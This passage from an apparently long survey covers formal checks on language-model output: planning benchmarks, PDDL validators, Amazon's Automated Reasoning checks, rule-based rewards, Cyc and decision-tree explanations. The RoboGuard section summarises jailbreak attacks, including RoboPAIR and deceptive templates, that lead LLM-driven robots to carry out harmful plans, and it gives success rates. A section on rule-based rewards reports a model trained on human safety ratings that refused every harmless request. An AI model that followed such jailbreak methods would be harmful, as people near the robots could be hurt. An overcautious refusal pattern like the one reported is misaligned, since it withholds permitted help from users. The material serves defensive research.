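Users would probably see smaller gains than these. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading programs, so the model got up to ten attempts with feedback from the grader, compared with a single attempt without it. An ordinary traveller has no grading program, though GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that, after small corrections, worked as well as the originals.

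### How well models plan unaided

The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files but no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

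| Model or planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

The result with random names is the strongest evidence against the recall explanation. Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle such as Sokoban from its structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the normal names. Gemini's performance relative to Scorpion Maidu varied widely by domain, which the averages don't show. Gemini solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners also used far less computing power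 than Gemini.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while conventional planners had difficulty at about 25. Gemini occasionally failed on still larger problems. In most of these tests, its plans were either optimal or invalid, with no gradual increase in length before the failures began.

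Models do worse on other tests. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), adding one sentence to a problem, such as "if you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after", roughly halved the success of four reasoning models. On the spatial puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the best planning average of the models tested, 49.8 per cent. It solved 81.9 per cent of the easy planning puzzles, while people solved 99.9 per cent. Strong planning in PDDL evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of problem.

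### What a strong planner still needs from a validator

With a weak model, the validator's main benefit was a higher success rate, but that benefit is shrinking. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that plan directly with the same models in a system that writes PDDL files and passes them to a planner. On four sets of standard problems, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent either way. The system still helped GPT-5.4 a good deal and raised GPT-5-mini from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent.

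Users still need to tell the valid plans from the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems. A person can't find one impossible step among several hundred by reading, but VAL can find it in a single pass through the plan. Past success is also a poor reason to skip the check if a model's failures come without warning, as they did in Bohnet and colleagues' tests.

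An agent that chooses its actions one at a time needs each one checked. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks in ordinary English and used hidden PDDL files to judge each action. The study deliberately used older models without special training for long reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern of errors is still informative. The best model solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan and 40 per cent when it acted step by step, where one impossible action ended the attempt. Of the failed complete plans, 89 per cent contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. The agents looked at the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to look when unsure. Adding a second copy of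 the model as a critic didn't reduce the failures.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that intercepts impossible actions, which would turn each of these fatal errors into a refused action. They leave open whether the agents would then recover, but the airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* suggest that some would.

A plan validator can't show that a task is impossible. If the hospital has no route to the laboratory, VAL will reject every plan the model offers, but showing that no plan exists requires a planner that can prove it, or a separate certificate that a program can check. The models in this study were no substitute, since they recognised an impossible task in only 8.9 per cent of attempts.

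### RoboGuard and other checks on robot plans

A language model that directs a robot can produce an executable plan to run somebody over. Preventing this requires safety rules as well as preconditions, but rules such as "do not harm people" don't mention any particular room or person. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to apply general rules to the scene around the robot.

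Before the robot starts, its designer supplies the rules and a description of what the robot can do. While it works, the robot maintains a map of places, objects and people. The second model reads the rules and the map, reasons through them one by one and writes constraints in temporal logic. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't talk it round directly. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, it might write:

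G ¬goto(region_3)

This means "at every step, do not go to region 3". A conventional program then turns the constraints into an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each action, and runs the proposed plan through it. The plan "go to region 1, go to region 3" breaks the constraint at its second action. If a plan passes, RoboGuard lets the robot carry it out. Otherwise, it discards the plan and has the robot follow the safety constraints. When the map changes, RoboGuard writes new constraints. In one trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the search because nobody was on the map yet, then blocked the approach once the robot had found someone.

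Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and finding where a bomb would do the most harm. Both language models were GPT-4o. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, is a program that searches for wording to get around a model's refusals.

| Attack in simulation | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
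| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map and the constraints | | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it, though the real scenes were easier than the hardest simulated ones.

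The second stage provably enforces every constraint it receives, so the remaining failures come from missing or wrong constraints. In some cases, the language model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. The map matters just as much, because if the camera misses a person, the system creates no constraint for them.

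Related systems apply the check at different stages. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) presents an earlier design that translates a user's rules into temporal logic and removes forbidden actions as the agent proposes them. SELP, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), has a model write several versions of a formula, chooses one by vote and uses it to restrict the plan as the model writes it. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to check each action, and it can block the action or order a new plan. This makes it more flexible about unfamiliar dangers, but its checks are only as reliable as the model's judgement.

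### Valid plans that are unsafe

VAL checks a plan using only the facts and effects in the domain file. The corrected hospital plan is valid, but so is a plan in which the robot leaves the sample on a hot radiator on the way, because the file has no fact about temperature. The engineer could add temperature and its effect on the sample, but would have to think of it first. Even then, the next plan might create a different hazard that the file omits, such as the robot blocking a fire exit.

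Some dangers don't show up in a plan's list of steps. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on household tasks in simulated homes, checking both plans and their execution against rules in temporal logic. About 90 per cent of the plans from GPT-5.5 and 92 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4.7 kept the rules, but only 67 and 55 per cent of the executions did. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the difference isn't a precise measure of what goes wrong between plan and action. In the recorded accidents, a robot put a phone where it could get wet and a lit candle close to paper. A step such as "Put the phone on the counter" leaves the exact spot open, so the robot may choose one beside the sink.

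### Errors in the domain file

A wrong domain file can be worse than an incomplete one. Suppose the engineer forgets the "door-open" condition in the "move" action. VAL then accepts the original three-step plan, and the robot drives into a closed door. When the door happens to be open, the plan works and nobody notices the mistake.

Language models make this kind of error when they write domain files. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examines 27 errors from failed trials in a simulated household, where o3-mini wrote the files. The most common mistakes were in the task file, such as invented facts or an impossible goal. Most of the domain-file errors that caused trouble in the simulator were missing or wrong preconditions and effects, and some went unnoticed in files that had produced successful runs.

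Programs catch errors of form much more easily than errors of meaning. A planner rejects a file with a missing bracket, and a model can usually repair it from the error message. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) manually examined 80 faulty translations of constraint problems from four domains. Most of the errors of meaning were wrongly defined constraints. The solver's messages can't reveal these, because the solver correctly solves the wrong problem. A second language model is not much of a safeguard. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model judged whether domain files contained errors of meaning and was right only 55 per cent of the time.

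Newer models still make many such mistakes. When Zhan and colleagues asked models to write household safety rules in temporal logic, 28.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's formulas and 23.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's differed in meaning from the reference versions. Almost none had syntax errors. The older Claude Sonnet 4 did better, with 17.8 per cent differing in meaning.

Splitting the translation into stages can help a great deal. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), models had to plan how to make a chemical from available ingredients. Every model failed every time it translated the chemical notation directly into PDDL. With the translation broken into stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved all the problems.

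### Chance and continuous change

Ordinary PDDL also assumes that every action has exactly the effects in the file, but a real gripper sometimes drops things. If each of 20 steps works 98 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 67 per cent of the time, yet VAL accepts it without qualification. Some tools calculate such risks, but they need a probability for every outcome. Zhan and colleagues explain that nobody has a workable probability model of what a language model will output, and that a realistic home has far too many states to check exhaustively. They check a sample of runs instead, which can reveal violations but can't prove that there are none.

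Quantities that change continuously cause a different difficulty. Suppose a battery's charge above its safe minimum is t⁴ − 3t + 1 at time t, and it must stay positive from t = 0 to t = 3. It is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so checking only the endpoints would miss that it is −1 at t = 1. VAL has to derive such a curve from the rates of change in the domain file, then find every point where it crosses zero. Howey and colleagues could do this for polynomials and some exponential functions. The power models for the Mars lander Beagle 2 were so complex that the researchers also had to solve some of the equations numerically. They had to restrict what a domain file may contain, because many equations that PDDL can express are impractical to solve.

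Formal translation is not always worthwhile when a task involves timing. AutoTAMP has a language model translate instructions into a temporal logic with exact times, then gives the result to a motion planner. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that on a task with only loose time limits, AutoTAMP succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, while a language model that planned the steps directly succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

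*EvoPlan* (2026) combines a PDDL plan with constraints on what a robot's sensors measure as it moves. The plan might require the robot to cross a room, while a constraint might require it to stay at least half a metre from any person throughout. If people are walking about, no validator can confirm in advance that the robot will keep that distance, so the robot has to keep measuring it and correcting its path.

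## Rule bases that check a model's answers

Plan validators and tool-call monitors work on input that is already in a formal language, but most of what a language model writes is ordinary prose, such as advice on whether a customer can get a refund. To check such advice, engineers have reused the two main parts of an expert system, a rule base and an inference engine that works out what follows from the rules. In MYCIN these parts produced the advice, but here they only have to confirm or refute what a language model has written.

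### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a company lets permanent staff take parental leave after 12 months of service, gives temporary staff none, and limits the leave to 16 weeks. As rules, the policy looks like this:

```
R1:  permanent and months ≥ 12  →  eligible
R2:  months < 12                →  not eligible
R3:  not permanent              →  not eligible
R4:  weeks_allowed = 16
```

An employee tells her company's chatbot that she has worked there for 14 months and asks about parental leave. The chatbot replies that she is eligible for up to 20 weeks. A language model extracts the fact she gave (months = 14) and splits the reply into two claims (eligible, and weeks_allowed = 20). For each claim, an SMT solver checks whether it could be true given the rules and the facts, and whether it could be false.

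| Claim | Can it be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leave can last 20 weeks | No, because of R4 | Yes | Invalid |
| She is eligible | Yes, if she is permanent | Yes, if she is temporary | Undetermined |
| She is eligible (after she adds that she is permanent) | Yes | No, because of R1 | Valid |

For an undetermined claim, the solver returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Here the scenarios differ in contract type, so the chatbot should ask about that. MYCIN prompted doctors for missing facts in much the same way. If neither the claim nor its opposite can be true, the facts contradict the rules, so either the employee has a fact wrong or the rule base contains an error.

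### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The main commercial system of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) made generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed results.

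The system first turns a customer's policy document into rules. It splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules for the solver. A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, such as "length of service" and "months employed". A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Experts can read the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test questions.

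When a chatbot answers a user, three language models separately translate the question and answer into facts and claims. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so differences in wording don't matter. By default, a claim gets a verdict only if all three translations agree. Otherwise the system reports that the translation is ambiguous. It doesn't block answers. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the chatbot operator's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

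An example from An and colleagues, about a park's admission fees, shows what a solver can add. A senior with $35.40 asks if that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The low-season fee is $37.50. A 40 per cent senior discount reduces it to $22.50, a processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the visitor has. The park also sells credits at 60 cents, each worth a dollar of admission. Using them cuts the discount to 25 per cent, which raises the total before tax to about $38.13. But if the visitor pays $15 of this with credits that cost $9, the total after tax is $35.34, and the visitor has enough. The solver found this option and returned "undetermined", with one scenario in which the money is enough and one in which it is not. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the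 chatbot's answer correct.

### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks approved about 15 of every 100 correct answers in An and colleagues' main test. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99 per cent figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A customer might conclude from this that the system recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers.

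The advertised figure probably comes from what the researchers call soundness, which they define as

1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked).

Soundness here is a rate, whereas a checker that is sound in the usual sense never approves a wrong answer. The test used 377 correct and 186 incorrect answers to questions about policy documents. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers by editing correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. They checked every answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The system approved an incorrect answer in 10 of these, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. It also failed to approve a correct answer in 962 of 1,131 checks, or 85 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

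A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100 per cent. Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong before checking, so the separate rates for correct and incorrect answers are more informative.

| Method | Incorrect answers approved | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
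| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT (looks for inconsistent responses) | 21.1% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| LINC (an academic system with a theorem prover) | 0.2% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

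Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the document and judged the answer directly, approved nearly four times as many correct answers as Amazon's system, but also about five times as many wrong ones. Its approvals were almost as likely to be right as Amazon's. With only one translation, Amazon's system did about as well as the unanimous judges, so the full system seems to approve fewer answers in large part because it discards those that its three models translate differently. Formal rules may help even without a solver. When language-model judges read the translated rules instead of the document, they approved 3.5 per cent of the incorrect answers and 24.7 per cent of the correct ones.

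An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because a wrong approval can harm a customer, while an unapproved answer can go to staff. If 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers are correct and the rates in the test hold, the system would approve about 142 of every 1,000 answers, and about one of those would be wrong. More than 850 would need revision or a human check. That might suit a bank that answers a few difficult questions about loans, but a busy help desk would gain little. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

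### Correcting the rules and the answers

Nobody had corrected the translated policies in that test. In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues compared an uncorrected rule base with one that people had spent several hours revising. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of wrong answers fell from two to none. But there were only 18 wrong answers, and only a third of the test questions were new to the people who revised the rules.

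One error came from an exception elsewhere in the document. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allows refunds in several special cases, including when the airline refuses to let a passenger board. The translation turned both statements into rules without exceptions. When a test question described a passenger denied boarding, the solver reported that the facts were impossible and returned the two conflicting rules. An expert could then add the exception. Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours without saying whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one, and only the airline can settle that.

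AWS has since added tools to help with such revisions. It acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined.

A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from undetermined answers, which the chatbot could fix by adding the missing condition. But repeated revision may produce an answer that satisfies the checker without being right. An and colleagues' test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's system approved an answer to one of them, the three language-model judges approved nine, and three other methods approved all 14.

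### Rules with conditions that need judgement

Arithmetic is enough to compare two durations, but not to decide whether a message encourages self-harm. Some guardrails (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) therefore combine learned classifiers with logical rules. *R²-Guard* (2024) does this with a probabilistic model that links categories of harm.

In a simplified version, one classifier gives a message a 40 per cent chance of containing instructions for self-harm, and another gives it a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. A person supplies the rule that instructions for self-harm are always unsafe. If the two estimates are independent, there are four possibilities:

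| Self-harm instructions? | Unsafe? | Probability before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12% |
| Yes | No | 28% |
| No | Yes | 18% |
| No | No | 42% |

The rule eliminates the 28 per cent case. The two unsafe cases make up 30 of the remaining 72 percentage points, so the chance that the message is unsafe rises from 30 to about 42 per cent. The rule corrects an inconsistency between the classifiers, but it can't help if both miss the harm. *R²-Guard* credits its explicit rules with making it more robust than guardrails that learn only from data, and names the work of writing them as its main limitation.

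*ShieldAgent* (2025) applies a similar combination to an agent's actions. It retrieves the rules relevant to an action, then plans a series of checks, using earlier successful plans as examples, to decide whether each condition in those rules is true. The logical result depends on these decisions being correct, and no proof covers them. The accompanying benchmark has 3,110 cases.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used rules with conditions of this kind to train a model instead of screening its output. In such training, a reward model usually scores a language model's answers according to what people seem to prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But human ratings can have unwanted effects. For example, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which was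 useless to people in other countries. The researchers therefore added a score based on written rules.

The rules combine simple statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" and "the answer criticises the user". For a request the model should refuse, for example, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above giving the forbidden content. Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

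reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a number such as one of these probabilities and each w is its weight. A program chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, a better answer scores at least 1 point more than a worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 1.8 and a judgemental one 2.0, and the grader puts the probability of criticism at 0.05 and 0.95. With a weight of −1.5 on criticism, the totals become about 1.7 and 0.6, so training now favours the polite refusal.

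The researchers judged the resulting models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules greatly reduced needless refusals but also reduced safety somewhat. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers. The model from the first attempt with human ratings had got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation, much as a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound. The method needs a capable grader, however. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of the time and the smallest only 44 per cent, and models trained with smaller graders refused too many harmless requests.

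### Cyc

Each of these rule bases covers a single policy or a limited set of harms. The most ambitious attempt at a general one is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give machines common sense. According to Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, it produced 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

Cyc's staff looked for knowledge that writers take for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" means the horse's, because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write this down in formal logic and generalise it as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads". Good generalisations saved a lot of work. Cyc would have needed around 100 million separate rules, such as "no moose is a mouse", to tell apart the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the staff loaded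 the standard biological classification and added one rule telling Cyc to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed using Cyc's knowledge to make language models more reliable. Cyc could look for arguments against a model's statements and reject those that conflict with common sense. It could also screen false statements out of training data, generate millions or billions of true ones to train on, and supply a traceable argument for an answer.

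To check a model's statements, Cyc would have to translate unrestricted English into its own logical language, CycL. Liu's essay describes this as unfinished, although translation from CycL to English had mostly worked since 2001. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models could help. They report that GPT-3 translated a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The translation at first amazed Cyc's team, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Current models would probably do much better, but Cyc would still need a correct translation of every statement it checked, on any subject.

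Even with a correct translation, Cyc could seldom prove a statement true or false. Most of its rules, such as "people love their children", hold only by default, so it collects arguments for and against an answer and determines which are stronger. Missing rules can also cause wrong conclusions. According to Liu's essay, an early version concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because it contained the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts but no rule about what makes something a statue.

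Speed was another problem. CycL can express what one person believes another intends, but reasoning in such an expressive language is very slow. Cyc therefore relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem, with a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

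Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the paper appeared. His proposal does not seem to have led to a working checker for language models. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex, which makes it hard for outsiders to try the idea. Liu's essay adds that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, so nobody outside Cycorp, the company that owns it, can say how well its common sense would catch errors. Cycorp now offers Cyc for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains.

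Cyc checked the output of a statistical system in at least one medical project, with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain it. For instance, a mutation might affect a nearby gene, whose protein then contributes to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else researchers could look for in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many links were confirmed or rejected, but they found that explaining a given link was far faster than having Cyc search for plausible causes unaided.

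### Why narrow rule bases have worked better

A company's leave policy needs only a list of a few dozen terms, and a language model can translate an answer by choosing from that list. If the answer contains something the list doesn't cover, the system can report that it has no translation. Cyc, by contrast, needed terms for anything a person might say.

A policy also defines what is true within its scope. If the company's rules require 12 months of service, an employee with 8 months is not eligible. A commonsense rule, such as that people love their children, only describes what usually happens. Exceptions to a policy still cause trouble, as they did with Ryanair's policy, but they are normally in the document, and the company has the authority to settle any doubt, which no one has for common sense.

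The same advantages apply to a table of drug interactions. To check a language model's advice, a program would have to identify the drugs in the advice and in the patient's record, then look up every pair. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, so the search takes almost no time. Pharmacists can also correct a single entry without considering its effect on millions of others. The program could not check whether the advice suits the patient's illness, and it would miss any interaction missing from the table.

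Narrow rule bases still need constant maintenance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes existing legal reasoning systems as dependent on exhaustive hand-written rules and upkeep by experts. Language models can now draft the rules, but if the leave policy changes from 12 months to 6 and nobody updates R2, the checker will reject correct answers and output the old rule as proof.

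## Rules and logic as explanations of learned models

A rule base can show that a chatbot's answer breaks a policy, but not how the chatbot arrived at that answer. In expert systems, the rules that produced a conclusion also explained it. Researchers have sought similar explanations for neural networks by imitating them with readable models, working out which inputs forced a decision, and translating small networks into programs.

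### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN recorded each consultation in a "history tree", as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry contained a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions MYCIN had asked the doctor and the rules it had tried. When a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal one level down.

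In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN goes up one level in its reasoning tree and prints the rule that links the question to the goal above it. Under this rule, an organism that is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch it in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three properties. The doctor can type HOW to go down the tree and see where a finding came from. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN names the rule it used. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

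The record also included rules that had failed, so MYCIN could explain why it had not reached some other conclusion. But, as the tutoring program showed, it could not give the medical reasons for its rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey cites a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. The order of MYCIN's questions could be equally hard to justify, because it often depended on which rule someone had entered first.

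Plans written in PDDL can be explained in much the same way. If someone asks why the hospital robot opens the door before picking up the sample, a validator can try the other order and report which precondition fails. This explains why the plan works, but not how a language model produced it.

A neural network's computation also leaves a complete record of every multiplication and addition. But even in the small ACAS Xu networks, a single advisory depends on thousands of weights, and no step in the record means anything like "the other aircraft is approaching from the left". The record therefore doesn't explain why the network gave that advisory.

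### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree asks a series of yes-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through the questions ends in a decision. To imitate a network, researchers record its decisions on many inputs and fit a tree to them. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the network, so a tree that matches the network in 980 of 1,000 test cases has a fidelity of 98 per cent.

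Imitating a controller is harder, because a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations that the network never got into. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore lets the tree take control and records what the network would have done in each situation that arises. It adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process. It also gives each situation a weight:

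weight = expected reward if the network stays in control − expected reward after the worst possible action

Suppose the task is to balance a pole. When the pole is almost upright, the two rewards might be 100 and 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, they might be 100 and 20. The weight is then 80, so VIPER draws that situation 80 times as often as the first when it trains the tree.

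The table shows the smallest trees that reached a given score in the video game *Pong*, where the maximum is 21. DAGGER is an earlier method that gives equal weight to all disagreements with the network.

| Score | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Nodes in DAGGER's tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point took VIPER's tree from 127 nodes to 769, which few people would read through. Tree size depends heavily on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole perfectly, while a simulated running robot needed 9,757 and still earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. The *Pong* tree also had an easier task than the network it imitated, because it received seven numbers,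 such as the ball's position and speed, while the network worked from the screen image. The tree therefore can't explain how the network finds the ball.

Bastani and colleagues report reward instead of fidelity, and they prove that an imitation with higher fidelity can earn less reward. In their example, an imitation that disagrees with the original in only a tiny share of the situations it encounters earns no reward, while another that disagrees far more often earns almost the maximum.

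*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. It finds the same trade-off between fidelity and simplicity across the field, with rule sets short enough to read missing unusual cases. Small changes in the data can also produce a very different decision tree, and a tree may need replacing when the network starts to receive new kinds of input.

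### Explaining the network or replacing it

The main objection to these imitations is that they can be wrong in the cases that matter most. A tree with 98 per cent fidelity disagrees with the model on 2 per cent of cases, which may include every patient with a rare disease, and the reader cannot tell from the tree which cases those are.

In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with a simplified version of *Pong*, the network played perfectly, and so did a 31-node tree in all its test games. An SMT solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so anyone using the tree to understand the network would have wrongly concluded that it did. The network may also have faults that the tree lacks, but the researchers had no way of finding out.

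A common response to an unreliable explanation is to deploy the readable model in place of the network. Its explanation is then correct by definition, and in this case the tree was also much easier to check. The researchers fixed the fault by adding one question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. In the full *Pong*, they measured how far a situation could change before the controller chose a different action. The tree took less than three seconds per situation. Reluplex, applied to a comparable network, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

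Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost in such a replacement. Stan and colleagues say that the move from readable models to neural networks often improved accuracy but reduced readability, though they cite Rudin (2019) among those who consider this trade-off a myth. VIPER's results support both views, since the trees lost no performance in *Pong* and a little with the running robot. But all these trees worked on numbers that already had a meaning. A tree that classifies photographs would have to test the brightness of individual pixels, and those tests would mean little to a reader.

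In one kind of hybrid system, a network recognises the objects in a picture and a set of rules reasons about them. The readable explanation covers only what happens after the network has named the objects. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, the explanation will clearly and correctly describe how the rules reached a bad decision. Hybrids of various kinds make up 45 per cent of the studies in Stan and colleagues' review, and their share has grown since 2020. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead restricts a transformer's structure so that its trained weights can be converted into code.

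### The inputs that force a decision

A solver can explain a single decision without imitating the network. It looks for a set of input features whose values force the decision, whatever values the other features have, and where removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. Researchers call this set an abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) illustrates the idea with a classifier that has four yes-no features.

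Their classifier behaves like a warning system with three smoke detectors and a maintenance switch. If exactly one detector is triggered, it is probably faulty, so a warning light comes on unless the switch is on. Currently, all three detectors are quiet, and the switch and light are off. To explain why the light is off, a program removes the fixed value of one feature at a time and uses the solver to check whether the light could then come on.

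| Feature released | Could the light come on? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance switch | No, because no detector is triggered | Leave it out |
| Detector A | Yes, if A alone is triggered | Keep it |
| Detector B | Yes, if B alone is triggered | Keep it |
| Detector C | Yes, if C alone is triggered | Keep it |

The light is therefore off because all three detectors are quiet, and the switch is irrelevant to this decision. This rule holds for every possible input, unlike a rule from an imitation tree.

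A decision may have several such explanations. If a bank approves anyone who owns a house or has both a job and savings, then for an applicant with all three, either the house alone or the job and savings together explain the approval. The program finds only one explanation, which may not be the shorter one, depending on which feature it releases first.

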